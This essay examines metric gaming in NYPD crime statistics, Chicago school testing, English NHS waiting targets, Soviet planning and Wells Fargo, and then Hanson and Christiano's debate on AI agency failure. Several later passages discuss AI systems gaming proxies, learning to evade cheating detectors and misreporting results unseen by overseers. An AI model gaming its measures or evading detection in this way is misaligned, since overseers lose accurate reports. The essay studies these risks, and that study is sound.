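In early 2011, after Schoolcraft's recordings had reached the press, Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review the audits. Their report came out in July 2013. According to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013), they estimated that the department had counted about 16,000 felony assaults in 2009 and missed another 619, an undercount of about 4%. Their recalculated changes from 2009 to 2010 were also slightly worse for the department in every category listed. Robberies had risen by 5.4% instead of 4.8%, and felony assaults by 2% instead of 1.1%. Burglaries had fallen by 4% instead of 4.3%, and grand larcenies by 2.9% instead of 3.6%.

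The review called the auditing program "robust" and "professional" but also found serious gaps in it. The department's annual figures did not account for errors among minor offenses, where a downgraded robbery ends up. The department had promised to retrain officers who made "egregious" errors, but it had no way of tracking whether the retraining happened.

Everyone the reviewers interviewed denied feeling pressure from superiors to manipulate reports, which contradicted the survey. Eterno replied, in Morganteen (2013), that the interviewees came from only four precincts, which the department had picked. The reviewers also had no power to compel evidence. Serving officers have good reasons to deny being pressured when they talk to a committee that the police commissioner set up. Anonymous retirees have fewer reasons to hold back, though old grudges could more easily affect their answers,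 so the survey is probably the better evidence on this point.

The estimate of missing crimes starts from existing reports, so it leaves out every victim whom an officer turned away.

None of this comes close to accounting for the fall in crime. The department has publicized a drop of 79.67% in major crime since 1990. If officers recorded every major crime in 1990 but hid 5% of them at the end of the period, the true drop would be about 78.6%. If they hid half at the end, it would still be about 59%.

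Crimes that are hard to hide also fell a great deal. The Society Pages, a sociology site, reproduces figures from the debate over the first survey. Homicides fell by 76%, from 1,951 in 1993 to 471 in 2009. Car thefts, which victims have to report to claim on their insurance, fell by 90%. Grand larceny, the easiest crime to downgrade, fell by only about 55%. If manipulation had produced most of the decline, one would expect grand larceny to have fallen fastest. A survey that asks people directly whether they have had a burglary also seems to support the official account.

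Hospital figures support Eterno and colleagues. Emergency room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline. Visits for firearm assaults rose from 224 to 514. The firearm figures look incomplete, since the city still had 471 homicides in 2009 and most people who get shot survive. Better hospital record-keeping may explain part of the increase. Still, the police have far more discretion in recording an assault than a homicide, and it's quite possible that assaults fell much less than homicides did.

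This was only partly a proxy failure, because crime fell along with the reported figures, though by less than the department claimed. Criminologists disagree about how much of the decline came from CompStat.

The police department's first figures still tend to understate crime. *Crime is mostly down in NYC* (Lane, 2026) compares the department's announcements with its later audits. For the second quarter of 2025, the department announced a 3.4% fall in major crime. It later added more than 900 crimes, which reduced the fall to 0.5%. John Hall, a retired deputy inspector, went through 95 monthly reports from 2018 to 2025 and found that the department had revised every one upward, by an average of 2.7%. The average revision for subway crime grew from 2.2% a year in 2018–2022 to 11.2% in 2025.

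Some revisions are innocent. A car reported stolen may turn out to be in a tow pound, for instance, but that revision lowers the count. If the first figures were merely rough, some of the 95 should have been too high. Detectives learn more as a case goes on, which may explain part of the upward tilt. The department's audits do find the missing crimes, and it publishes the correction, but this happens months after the press conference, when few people are paying attention.

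Washington, which adopted parts of CompStat from 2002, let its checks on crime data lapse. The city's inspector general reviewed those checks after allegations that officers had been downgrading crimes. According to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), in 2013 the police shut down the independent unit that reviewed crime reports and never replaced it. The division responsible for spotting internal risks had never examined whether crime reports were accurate. The department has accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations, except for the part that would have let its new reviewers analyze how the city's emergency call center first classifies calls. Those calls are about the closest thing a city has to a record of complaints that the police don't write themselves.

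### Cheating on school tests in Chicago

The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt found a way to detect gaming without a whistleblower. For *Rotten Apples* (2003), they obtained Chicago elementary school pupils' answers to each question on the city's annual reading and mathematics tests in the 1990s. They suspected that some teachers had altered the answer sheets after the pupils handed them in.

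A teacher who fills in pupils' answers in a hurry is likely to give many of them the same run of answers. Jacob and Levitt therefore looked for classes with long blocks of identical answers, classes whose answers were too similar overall, and pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. They also looked for classes that made a huge gain one year and did badly the next, since children keep most of what they have really learned, but a false score disappears when they move on to an honest teacher.

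Each clue can have an innocent cause. An excellent teacher produces large gains, and a class that has just studied a topic together may give similar answers. Jacob and Levitt counted a classroom as suspicious only if it stood out on both. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in 4–5% of classrooms each year. This is a lower bound because the method misses teachers who change a few answers at random or give the class extra time.

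In 1996, in the middle of the period, Chicago began putting schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and making pupils in certain grades repeat the year if they scored too low. Cheating then increased, mostly in classrooms where pupils had been doing badly. This is better evidence for Campbell's law than the police survey because it compares the same school system and the same kind of test before and after the change, and doesn't depend on memory.

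In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt test their method. Pupils in more than a hundred classrooms took a second test a few weeks after the first, this time with their teachers kept away from the answer sheets. Scores fell by more than a full grade level on average in the classrooms with suspicious answers, but held up in those that had made large gains without suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt could therefore use the method to distinguish cheating from very good teaching, which they could not have done with a simple rule against large gains.

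Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, list cheating scandals in at least six American states and point out that the cheating also harms honest teachers. A teacher who inherits a class with inflated scores and doesn't cheat appears to have set the children back, and may lose the job.

Most teachers didn't alter answer sheets, but they could still raise scores without teaching the children much. In a 2005 study of the same reforms, Jacob found that scores on the test that decided promotion and probation rose sharply compared with both Chicago's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. The reforms did not raise younger pupils' scores on Illinois's much lower-stakes state test. After looking at individual questions, Jacob concluded that the gains came from skills specific to the high-stakes test and from pupils trying harder. Teachers also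 placed more children in special education and shifted time away from science and social studies, which didn't count.

The low-stakes test is an imperfect measure of what children know, because it covers somewhat different material and some children won't try hard on a test that has no consequences. But if the reforms had made younger pupils generally better at reading and mathematics, some of that improvement should have appeared on both tests.

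### Who catches a false number

Christiano expects people to respond to a failing proxy by choosing a better one. The police and school cases suggest also keeping a second measure to check the first. Homicide counts and the Illinois test both served this purpose. Precinct commanders had strong reasons to want a low murder count, but homicides are hard to reclassify. The Illinois test would have been easy to corrupt, but people left it alone because they had little to gain.

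Checks of the second kind are fragile. If officials start ranking schools by a neglected test because it is more accurate than the official one, they give teachers a reason to corrupt it. The same thing happens when AI developers train a system on the test they had been using to check it. Manheim suggests keeping the choice of measure secret, or choosing it at random or afterward, so that people can't prepare. The Chicago retest and New York's unannounced audits worked roughly this way. Manheim concedes that secrecy raises problems of fairness. A teacher could reasonably object to being dismissed over an unannounced test, but this concern doesn't apply to a machine learning system, so the method may suit AI better than schools.

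Campbell's link between stakes and corruption, on the other hand, seems to be a bigger problem for machine learning than for institutions. A precinct commander wants good figures, but also wants to catch robbers, stay out of court and keep the respect of the other officers. Training selects on the score alone, so the stakes attached to the score are as high as they can be from the start.

People often expose others who tamper with a measure. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, cites CompStat as an example and worries that opaque AI systems might not get caught. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that AI systems are easier to interpret than humans, although a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to interpret than the institution.

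The New York case gives Clarke some support. Police Magazine (2010) reported that two sergeants and two officers from Schoolcraft's precinct faced internal charges over a single robbery complaint. If it takes four people to keep one robbery out of the crime figures, a department that omits thousands has many potential witnesses, while an automated system could omit them without any.

But exposure in New York was slow and didn't fix much. The two main police unions said in March 2004 that downgrading was common knowledge in the department. Schoolcraft went to internal affairs in 2008 and 2009 and suffered retaliation for it. The official review appeared in 2013, and the monthly figures were still too low in 2025. New York is therefore a poor example for contrasting AI with self-correcting human institutions.

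Shah is also partly right. Testers can easily have software classify the same theft a thousand times, raising the value of the stolen phone by a dollar each time, and see where the answers change. They can't do this with a sergeant. The test would quickly reveal a system that understates values to keep thefts under the limit for grand larceny. Jacob and Levitt's kind of detective work should also be easier when a computer records every decision.

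Cheating would be harder to detect if the AI system had learned to avoid the detector. The Chicago teachers who cheated were clumsy, and they didn't know anyone would look for repeated blocks of answers. If developers penalize a system whenever a detector catches it, training keeps the behavior that the detector doesn't flag, which may be honest work or better cheating.

Victims can also expose manipulated figures, and this is where Christiano's 2019 story differs most from New York. A woman whose robbery report disappears still knows she was robbed, and she can tell a reporter or answer a crime survey. The deceived investors in Christiano's story have no reason to complain.

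## Waiting-time targets in English health care

Criminologists disagree about how much CompStat helped New York, partly because they had no equivalent city without it for comparison. The hospital targets that England adopted in 2000 are easier to judge because Scotland had nearly the same health service and chose not to copy them. Researchers could therefore look for benefits as well as cheating, and they found both.

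The tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) treats most patients for free, so it has long rationed planned operations by making people wait. In the early 1990s some waited more than two years. Tony Blair's Labour government promised shorter waits, and in 2000 it published a schedule of falling limits. By March 2001 nobody was to wait more than 18 months for admission to hospital. The limit then fell in steps of three months until it reached six months in December 2005.

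### Stars and sanctions

The government enforced these limits with star ratings. Each NHS trust (an organization that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services) received between zero and three stars a year. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) dates the first ratings to 2001 and the last to July 2005. A rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, but a few key targets, prominently those for waiting times, mattered most. Managers of badly rated trusts could lose their jobs, while well-rated trusts got more independence and could keep some of their surpluses. Gwyn Bevan, a professor of management science, and Christopher Hood, a professor of government, called the system "targets and terror."

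The best-known target required hospitals, from December 2004, to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of accident and emergency (A&E) patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95% in 2010 and later added fines. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95% target in a week was fined about $300 for each patient who had waited more than four hours, while hospitals received an average of about $140 for treating an emergency patient.

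From 1996, ambulance services had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, the immediately life-threatening ones, within eight minutes. The target had little effect for years, and in 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts managed only 40%. In 2002–03 the same target became a key target for the star ratings, so managers now had to worry about missing it. By the end of that year the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

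### What rule by targets assumes

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, argue that a system like this depends on two assumptions. One is that the measured part of the work can stand in for the whole. They borrow a distinction between "dials," which measure something well, and "tin openers," which only show that something needs investigating. A waiting time is close to a dial, but a hospital's crude death rate is a tin opener, because a high rate may only mean that the hospital treats sicker patients. For much of the quality of care, there were no usable data.

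The other assumption is that gaming stays rare, which depends on the people involved. Bevan and Hood describe four types:

- "Saints" report their own failures. One London trust twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant program, and it suspended the program itself.
- "Honest triers" don't volunteer bad news but don't falsify anything either.
- "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but cheat when they have a reason and an opportunity.
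- "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. The example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients.

Targets can work if most managers are, and remain, what Bevan and Hood call "saints" or "honest triers". Bevan and Hood doubt that this will happen, because an honest manager who reports a missed target may see a less honest one get a better star rating.

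The government also has trouble telling why a trust reports success. The trust may really be doing well, or it may be neglecting work that nobody measures, falsifying its figures, or meeting the target in a way that defeats its purpose. In 2005 a voter confronted Blair with an example of the last problem. Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, so many practices refused to book appointments further ahead than that.

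### The Soviet factory director

Bevan and Hood took their three main kinds of gaming from studies of Soviet industry, where planners set state enterprises production targets for some sixty years. The best known is the ratchet effect. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a director who did very well could expect a harder target. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent."

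Suppose a factory has a target of 100 tons and could make 125. If it delivers 125, the planners may ask for 125 next year, and an ordinary year will then look like a failure. If it delivers 105, the director gets credit for beating the plan and keeps some capacity in reserve. The country loses 20 tons, and the planners never find out that the factory could have made 125.

Planners can avoid the ratchet by giving everyone the same target, but this worsens a second problem, which Bevan and Hood call a threshold effect. Anyone already doing better than the target can safely slip back toward it. The third problem, output distortion, means reaching the target at the expense of something unmeasured, which in Soviet factories was often quality.

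England's limits on waits for planned operations seem to have avoided much of the first two problems, perhaps by luck. The government announced the whole schedule of limits in advance, so a hospital that did well did not get a harder target as a result. Because the limit kept falling, a hospital also gained little by letting everyone wait just under the current one.

Soviet supervisors had an interest in the same indicators as the enterprise directors they oversaw, so they tolerated gaming and sometimes encouraged it. Bevan and Hood suspected a milder version of this in England, where the government wanted good figures, much of the data came from the trusts it was rating, and nobody audited those data systematically.

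### Gaming in ambulances, emergency rooms and eye clinics

If ambulance crews record their response times honestly, the number of calls should fall gradually between seven and nine minutes. In some trusts, recorded times instead spiked at eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. Government inspectors found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. Trusts also differed on when to start the clock, and the share of emergency calls that they put in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some allegedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more people within eight minutes. This would have improved the figures without any false records, but rural patients would have waited longer.

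Some emergency departments brought in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring waiting times. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for emergency patients who needed one, and staff in at least one trust put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

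The worst documented harm occurred at a large hospital's eye clinic. The hospital met its target for new patients, without having to falsify waiting times, by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood collected, between 7% and 33% of the organizations examined had gamed their figures. That is a rough range, since most of the evidence came from scattered inquiries. Surveys of patients provide a better check on the overall improvement:

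| | Official four-hour figures | Patients who said they spent under four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 139 of 158 hospital trusts reached 90% | 69% |
| 2004–05 | 96% of patients | 77% |

Patients may misremember how long they waited, but unlike hospitals, they had no star rating to protect. Their answers suggest that the official figures greatly overstated performance, but that waits did get shorter.

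### England compared with Scotland

Bevan and Hood thought that nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement was real. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) tried to find out by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries had shared a health policy until 1999, when Scotland took control of its own. Scotland kept a looser 12-month guarantee for planned operations, but did not publish each hospital's waiting times or threaten managers with dismissal. The economists used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in Scottish waits after 2000 from the change in English ones. Relative to Scotland, the share of people on the English list who had waited more than six months fell by about 20%, and the share who had waited more than a year fell by about 60%.

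A hospital might meet a waiting-time target by neglecting other patients. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, looked for signs of this in hospital records from 1997 to 2004.

| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait of patients treated | 13 days shorter |
| Wait at the 90th percentile (one patient in ten waits longer) | 55 days shorter |
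| Wait at the 10th percentile | 1 day longer |
| Planned admissions | 11% more |
| Emergency admissions | No clear change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 percentage points lower |

Much of the 13-day difference comes from waits growing longer in Scotland. The published coefficients imply that the average wait fell by roughly 4.5 days in England and rose by roughly 8 in Scotland. The 13-day figure measures the effect of the targets only if English waits would also have grown without them. That is plausible, because the two countries had similar trends before the policy, and waits in Wales and Northern Ireland later moved much as they did in Scotland. Still, an English patient comparing 2003 with 1998 would have seen the average wait fall by less than 13 days.

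These targets probably contributed little to the lower death rates. Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals under more and less pressure and found no relationship between pressure and deaths. It is safer to conclude that the targets did no harm large enough to show up in mortality.

Their measure of pressure was the share of patients on a hospital's list who would pass the limit within three months unless treated. When that share rose by one percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients that quarter. It also removed 14 more people from the list and suspended 8 more, whose waiting time then stopped counting. Some of the removals were routine, since people die, recover or go elsewhere, but the pressure also encouraged hospitals to take people off their lists as well as treat them.

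Propper and colleagues acknowledge that their quality measures are crude and cover only people whom hospitals treated. The 25 patients who lost their sight while waiting for follow-up appointments would not appear in any of them.

### The four-hour target and deaths

The four-hour target applied to all of England at once, and there were no systematic data on emergency waits from before it. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, therefore studied the distribution of waiting times under the target. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly as the wait lengthens, but a very large number left just before four hours. The economists estimated the smooth curve expected without the target and compared it with the actual waits to work out how many patients the target had affected and by how much.

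For those patients, waits were 21 minutes (8%) shorter on average, and deaths within 30 days were 14% lower. After a year the reduction in deaths was about 3%, partly because more of these patients had died of other causes by then or would have died anyway. The estimate depends on hospitals not having hurried healthier patients through first. Gruber and colleagues compared patients' recorded characteristics and found little sign of this, although doctors can see things about a patient that are not recorded.

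The target clearly distorted medical decisions. Computer screens changed color as patients approached the limit, and one medical student complained that after three hours a patient's name "lights up like a Christmas tree." Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been made only to stop the clock, since the patients received hardly any further treatment. The extra admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by roughly 5%.

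The pattern of deaths suggests that patients survived because they waited less, not because hospitals admitted more of them. The amount by which the target shortened waits depended on the severity of patients' conditions but little on how crowded the wards were, and the reverse was true of its effect on admissions. The reduction in deaths, like the reduction in waits, varied with severity and hardly at all with crowding. A summary on VoxEU cautions that this part of the analysis is not causal, but a separate study of more than five million English patients is consistent with it. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports that the study found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival.

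Emergency departments and ambulance services both recorded a suspicious spike in times just under their limits, probably for different reasons. An ambulance crew stuck in traffic can't do much to arrive at seven minutes and fifty seconds, so a spike there suggests false records. Emergency departments can produce a spike without falsifying anything, because a doctor can decide at three hours and fifty minutes to stop waiting and admit a patient. Some hospitals may have falsified times as well, but that would not explain any fall in deaths.

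### The targets in 2026

The NHS last met the 95% standard in 2013–14. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E*, published in September 2026, performance fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and had recovered only to 74.9% by 2025–26. The official standard is still 95%, but since 2023 NHS England has set easier interim targets, most recently 85% by 2028–29.

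The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* (2026) reports that the share of patients spending 12 hours or more in A&E has tripled since before the pandemic. Wilkinson (2026), in *Investment in EDs has not cut lengthy waiting times as promised*, puts the number of people waiting that long at more than 1.7 million. They are twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving as those who wait two hours, though they may also be sicker to begin with.

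A threshold effect could be part of the explanation. Once a patient has been in the emergency department for more than four hours, the four-hour target gives the hospital no further reason to hurry. Full wards are probably a bigger cause. In 2025–26, 14.2% of hospital stays involved a delayed discharge, and emergency departments can't move patients into occupied beds.

The results for planned operations are mixed. The Health Foundation, a charity, found that the NHS met its main interim target in March 2026, with 65% of waits under 18 weeks, but missed four others. *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* (2026), from the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, describes how progress speeds up near deadlines, helped by a rise in "unreported removals" from the list. The Trust considers these removals legitimate but wants the government to be open about how much they contribute. They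 resemble the removals that Propper and colleagues found twenty years earlier, and outsiders still can't easily tell good record-keeping from gaming.

### When a crude target helps

The four-hour target very likely saved lives, even though it took no account of what was wrong with the patient. One reason is that waiting is bad in itself. The backofmind newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that Goodhart's law applies only to indirect measures. If a vaccination program aims to reduce smallpox cases, the number of cases remains a good measure of smallpox. A reader replied below the post that officials can count only *reported* cases, which they can reduce by testing less. Both points apply to waiting times in England, because shorter waits were worth having but hospitals could still fake them.

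It also matters that managers had few easy ways to cheat. They could delay a suspension letter or park a trolley in a corridor, but seeing patients sooner was often the simplest way to report shorter waits. This might not hold for a system that can search through millions of strategies, like the automated police department in the 2019 story.

Christiano's story is compatible with the English results, because in it proxies also bring real benefits for a while. But the results rule out the simplistic argument that the use of a crude proxy is enough to predict disaster. A prediction also has to account for how hard people optimize for the proxy, who checks it, and whether anyone can withdraw it.

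The ambulance target changed little until the star ratings put a serious penalty behind it. Reported performance then jumped, and a third of trusts had doctored their response times. Propper and colleagues likewise found that treatment and the tidying of waiting lists rose together. Their method fits a single trend, so it can't show whether extra pressure beyond some point produces mostly gaming.

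An overseer who benefits from a high score, as the Soviet ministries did, is a poor judge of whether the score was obtained honestly. The same applies to a company that trains an AI system and then advertises its test results.

The government could also withdraw the English targets easily, a choice people no longer have in the last stage of Christiano's story. It dropped the star ratings after five years, and the four-hour target has since become less demanding. Withdrawing targets has drawbacks too. Wales abandoned its waiting-time targets after 1999, and in March 2003, 16% of the people on its list for planned admission had waited more than a year, compared with almost nobody in England according to the official figures.

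### Proposed remedies

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets because they thought the alternatives had failed too. Like Manheim, they wanted measurement to be less predictable. A government could hold back the details of what it will measure and publish them afterward, just as drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on or what speed sets them off.

They use Shipman to explain why this matters. A statistical check on deaths among family doctors' patients would have identified him in 1988, if anyone had run one. But he seems to have stopped killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so if he had known the threshold, he would probably have stayed below it. Meanwhile, the check would have cast suspicion on innocent doctors with elderly patients.

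They also wanted proper audits of the data. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three.

Bevan and Hood's last proposal was to send inspectors to visit trusts in person. Inspectors who had done so found some of the best evidence of gaming, including the doctored ambulance times. Research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia found that at least one member of staff gave inspectors a useful tip during nearly every inspection. Bevan and Hood think a visit might also have exposed the very high death rates at the children's heart surgery unit in Bristol, where staff were distressed about them.

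This evidence shows that audits and visits find gaming, but not how much they prevent, because nobody compared trusts that expected a visit with those that did not.

Others would change the targets themselves. The Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024), published when the NHS was missing nine of its eleven official waiting-time standards, recommends setting only a few targets and basing them on how much care the service can provide. It adds that a single national target is irrelevant to hospitals far above or far below it. The backofmind post favors several overlapping measures that managers replace regularly and use as a reason to investigate, without heavy penalties. Avoiding heavy penalties would reduce the incentive to cheat, but the ambulance target did little until it carried penalties.

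## Robin Hanson's objection from the economics of agents

In April 2019, a month after Christiano's essay appeared, the economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that what economists know about agents counts against the essay's story, although most of the older work on failing measures seems to support it. The economic theory of agents starts from the problem of getting somebody else to do a job for you, and it covers the trade-offs involved. For example, heavy penalties made English ambulance services take their response-time target seriously, but also encouraged false records.

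### How an agent earns a rent

A principal has to pay any agent who uses time or resources. An agency rent is what the agent gets beyond that because the principal and the agent's competitors can't see everything the agent knows and does. Delegation can also go badly without enriching the agent, when the principal gets less of what they wanted, which Hanson calls agency failure.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains hidden effort with the example of a gold mine. A version with simpler numbers shows where a rent comes from. Suppose a miner finds gold two times in three when working hard and one time in three when slacking. Hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $30 in effort. An owner who could watch the miner would pay $30 for hard work and nothing for slacking.

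An owner who sees only whether the miner found gold has to offer a bonus for finding it. The bonus must be at least $90, because hard work raises the chance of earning it by a third, and a third of $90 just covers the miner's $30 worth of effort. With a $90 bonus, the miner earns $60 on average, and the $30 beyond the value of the effort is a rent.

The rent depends on how much the owner can infer from the result. If a slacking miner finds gold half the time, the bonus has to be $180 and the rent rises to $90. A rival miner can't undercut the first by offering to work for a $50 bonus, since anyone on those terms would slack. Competition could still remove the rent if applicants could pay for the job in advance.

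### Paying for the measured part of a job

The miner has only one task. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) examined what happens when an agent has several and the principal can measure only some of them. They begin with the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills on the test.

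For example, an agent might have 10 hours to divide between measured work *x* and unmeasured work *y*. The value produced is *xy*, so both kinds of work are necessary. The agent cares about that value but also receives a bonus *b* for each hour of *x*, and so maximizes *xy* + *bx*. Since *y* is 10 − *x*, the agent chooses *x* = 5 + *b*/2.

| Bonus per hour of *x* | Hours of *x* | Hours of *y* | Value *xy* |
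|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The value is 25 − *b*²/4, so a small bonus does little harm, but a large enough one makes the work worthless. An employer who sees only *x* would think each row was better than the one above.

Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model, this illustration fixes the total hours, so a bonus can't produce extra work. In their model, a homeowner hires a contractor who is willing to work up to a certain number of hours without extra pay, and longer for a bonus. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. An hour of either kind of work takes the contractor the same effort, and the job is worthless if the contractor completely neglects the unmeasured part.

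With a fixed fee, the contractor doesn't care how the hours are divided and can follow the homeowner's wishes. If the homeowner adds any bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns more by spending time on that instead of on detail. The contractor then works longer than before, spends no time on detail and produces nothing of value, so the fixed fee is best. Economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risky pay, but this result holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

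A contractor with some pride in the work wouldn't abandon it over a tiny bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a more general rule, which for an agent who doesn't mind risk comes down to:

best bonus = value of an extra hour of measured work − (hours of unmeasured work it displaces × value of each of those hours)

Suppose an extra hour of measured work is worth $40 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, which is worth $80 an hour. The best bonus is then zero. If it displaces more than half an hour, then under the rule, measured work should be penalized. If the two tasks help each other, as teaching grammar might help a teacher teach good writing, the bonus should be larger than the measured work alone would justify.

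Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this could explain why employers use incentive pay so much less than earlier theories predicted. In the electronics industry, some firms employed their own sales staff and others used independent agents. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was difficulty in measuring what each person sold. Employers can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or forbid distractions instead of rewarding good work.

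The fixed fee works only if the agent will do some good work without being rewarded for it. That is a reasonable assumption for many contractors and teachers, but much less clearly so for a machine learning system trained only to raise a score.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, shows how far a measure can drift from its purpose under a strong incentive. According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020), the bank put more emphasis on sales volume from 1998 and relied on "cross-selling," or selling additional products to existing customers. The bank said publicly that its sales started from customers' needs, but managers could count products more easily than they could tell whether customers needed them.

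Branch employees under pressure to meet the goals forged signatures, opened accounts without permission and moved customers' money into them. Staff called these practices "gaming." The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* (2016) reports the bank's estimate that employees opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and submitted 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorized. The bureau expected refunds of at least $2.5 million, little more than a dollar for each suspect account, so most of the accounts probably earned the bank almost nothing.

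Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that employees will neglect service to make sales, but the bank's employees also invented sales. Some changed customers' contact details so that the bank couldn't reach them for satisfaction surveys. In the cases of New York's police and Chicago's schools, a second measure helped to check the first, but here the employees under pressure had access to both.

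The SEC's *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020) describes how the bank also kept promoting its cross-selling figures to investors between 2012 and 2016, although unused, unneeded and unauthorized accounts had inflated the figures. This resembles Christiano's deceived investor, except that the deception eventually came out.

Top managers in the retail bank knew about the gaming as early as 2002. In 2004 the bank's internal investigators recommended abolishing the sales goals, according to Lincoln Daily News' *'Best banker in America'* (2017), but nobody acted on the recommendation. The bank dismissed employees instead, and Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* puts the number at 5,300 over five years. The board says it learned this figure only when regulators announced their penalties in September 2016.

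That month Wells Fargo (2016) announced that it would drop all product sales goals in its retail bank. This was roughly the remedy implied by Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and it came twelve years after the investigators' report. Outsiders with legal power then supervised the repairs for years. The Federal Reserve (2026) did not end its own enforcement action, begun in 2018, until March 2026.

### Why Hanson expected ordinary losses

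Hanson had argued for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about whether a single obscure AI system might improve itself so fast that it took over the world in a weekend. Hanson thought economic history made this very unlikely, since most innovation comes in small steps spread over many industries. He also used economics to object to Christiano's essay, but drew on research on agency instead of growth.

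Hanson expects losses from delegation to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If the gold and the miner's effort both double in value, the rent doubles from $30 to $60, and the owner's profit doubles too. More capable AI agents should therefore produce more for people while also keeping or wasting more. Hanson reads Christiano as predicting instead that rents and failures will grow so much faster than the benefits that people end up catastrophically worse off than before.

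Hanson writes that economists have found agency to be harder when agents' actions and information are more hidden, results are noisier, or the parties are more impatient or more averse to risk. It is also harder when agents are harder to replace or can coordinate more easily, or when principals can threaten more extreme outcomes. Hanson's list does not include intelligence. Economists "typically" model agents as perfectly rational, which Hanson equates with infinitely smart, and the rents in these models are usually modest.

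Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. He suspects the child would do better with cleverer advisers, not worse. He concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who think AI agents are radically different from human ones. Even if they are, he sees little reason to work on the problem so long before anyone knows what powerful AI will look like.

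The ten-hour example supports Hanson up to a point. Suppose a more capable agent does 20 hours' worth of work, and the bonus stays at 10. The agent spends 15 hours on *x* and 5 on *y*, and the value rises from 0 to 75. The badly chosen bonus still reduces the value by 25, but that is now a quarter of what the agent could have produced, rather than all of it as before.

Greater ability can also mean being better at faking records. Suppose the agent learns to fake them so that an hour of faking registers as three hours of measured work but produces nothing. With a bonus of 4, the agent now spends all ten hours faking, and the value drops from 21 to 0. The trick makes no difference if there is no bonus. So the effect of a smarter agent depends on what it gets better at and on whether the principal knows enough to lower the bonus.

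### Christiano on weaker principals

Christiano replied in the comments on Hanson's post that these models make the principal infinitely smart too. He thought economists would treat a gap in intelligence much like a gap in information, because a person who can't work something out is in the same position as someone who was never told. Hidden information is a standard source of agency losses, so a less intelligent principal should suffer them as well.

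Rohin Shah added that a perfectly rational principal can always refuse to delegate, and so by assumption never ends up worse off for having an agent. In the ten-hour example, such a principal would foresee the damage and set the bonus at zero, whereas an employer who sees only *x* would raise it to 10 and be pleased with the result. Christiano's story is about the second kind of employer, which the standard model rules out.

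Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, such as information about the agent's own ability or effort, and that there is no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of this information. He added that existing models with a less rational principal and a perfectly rational agent don't produce huge additional rents. He said that if Christiano believed a gap in intelligence produces large losses, he should offer a concrete model that shows it.

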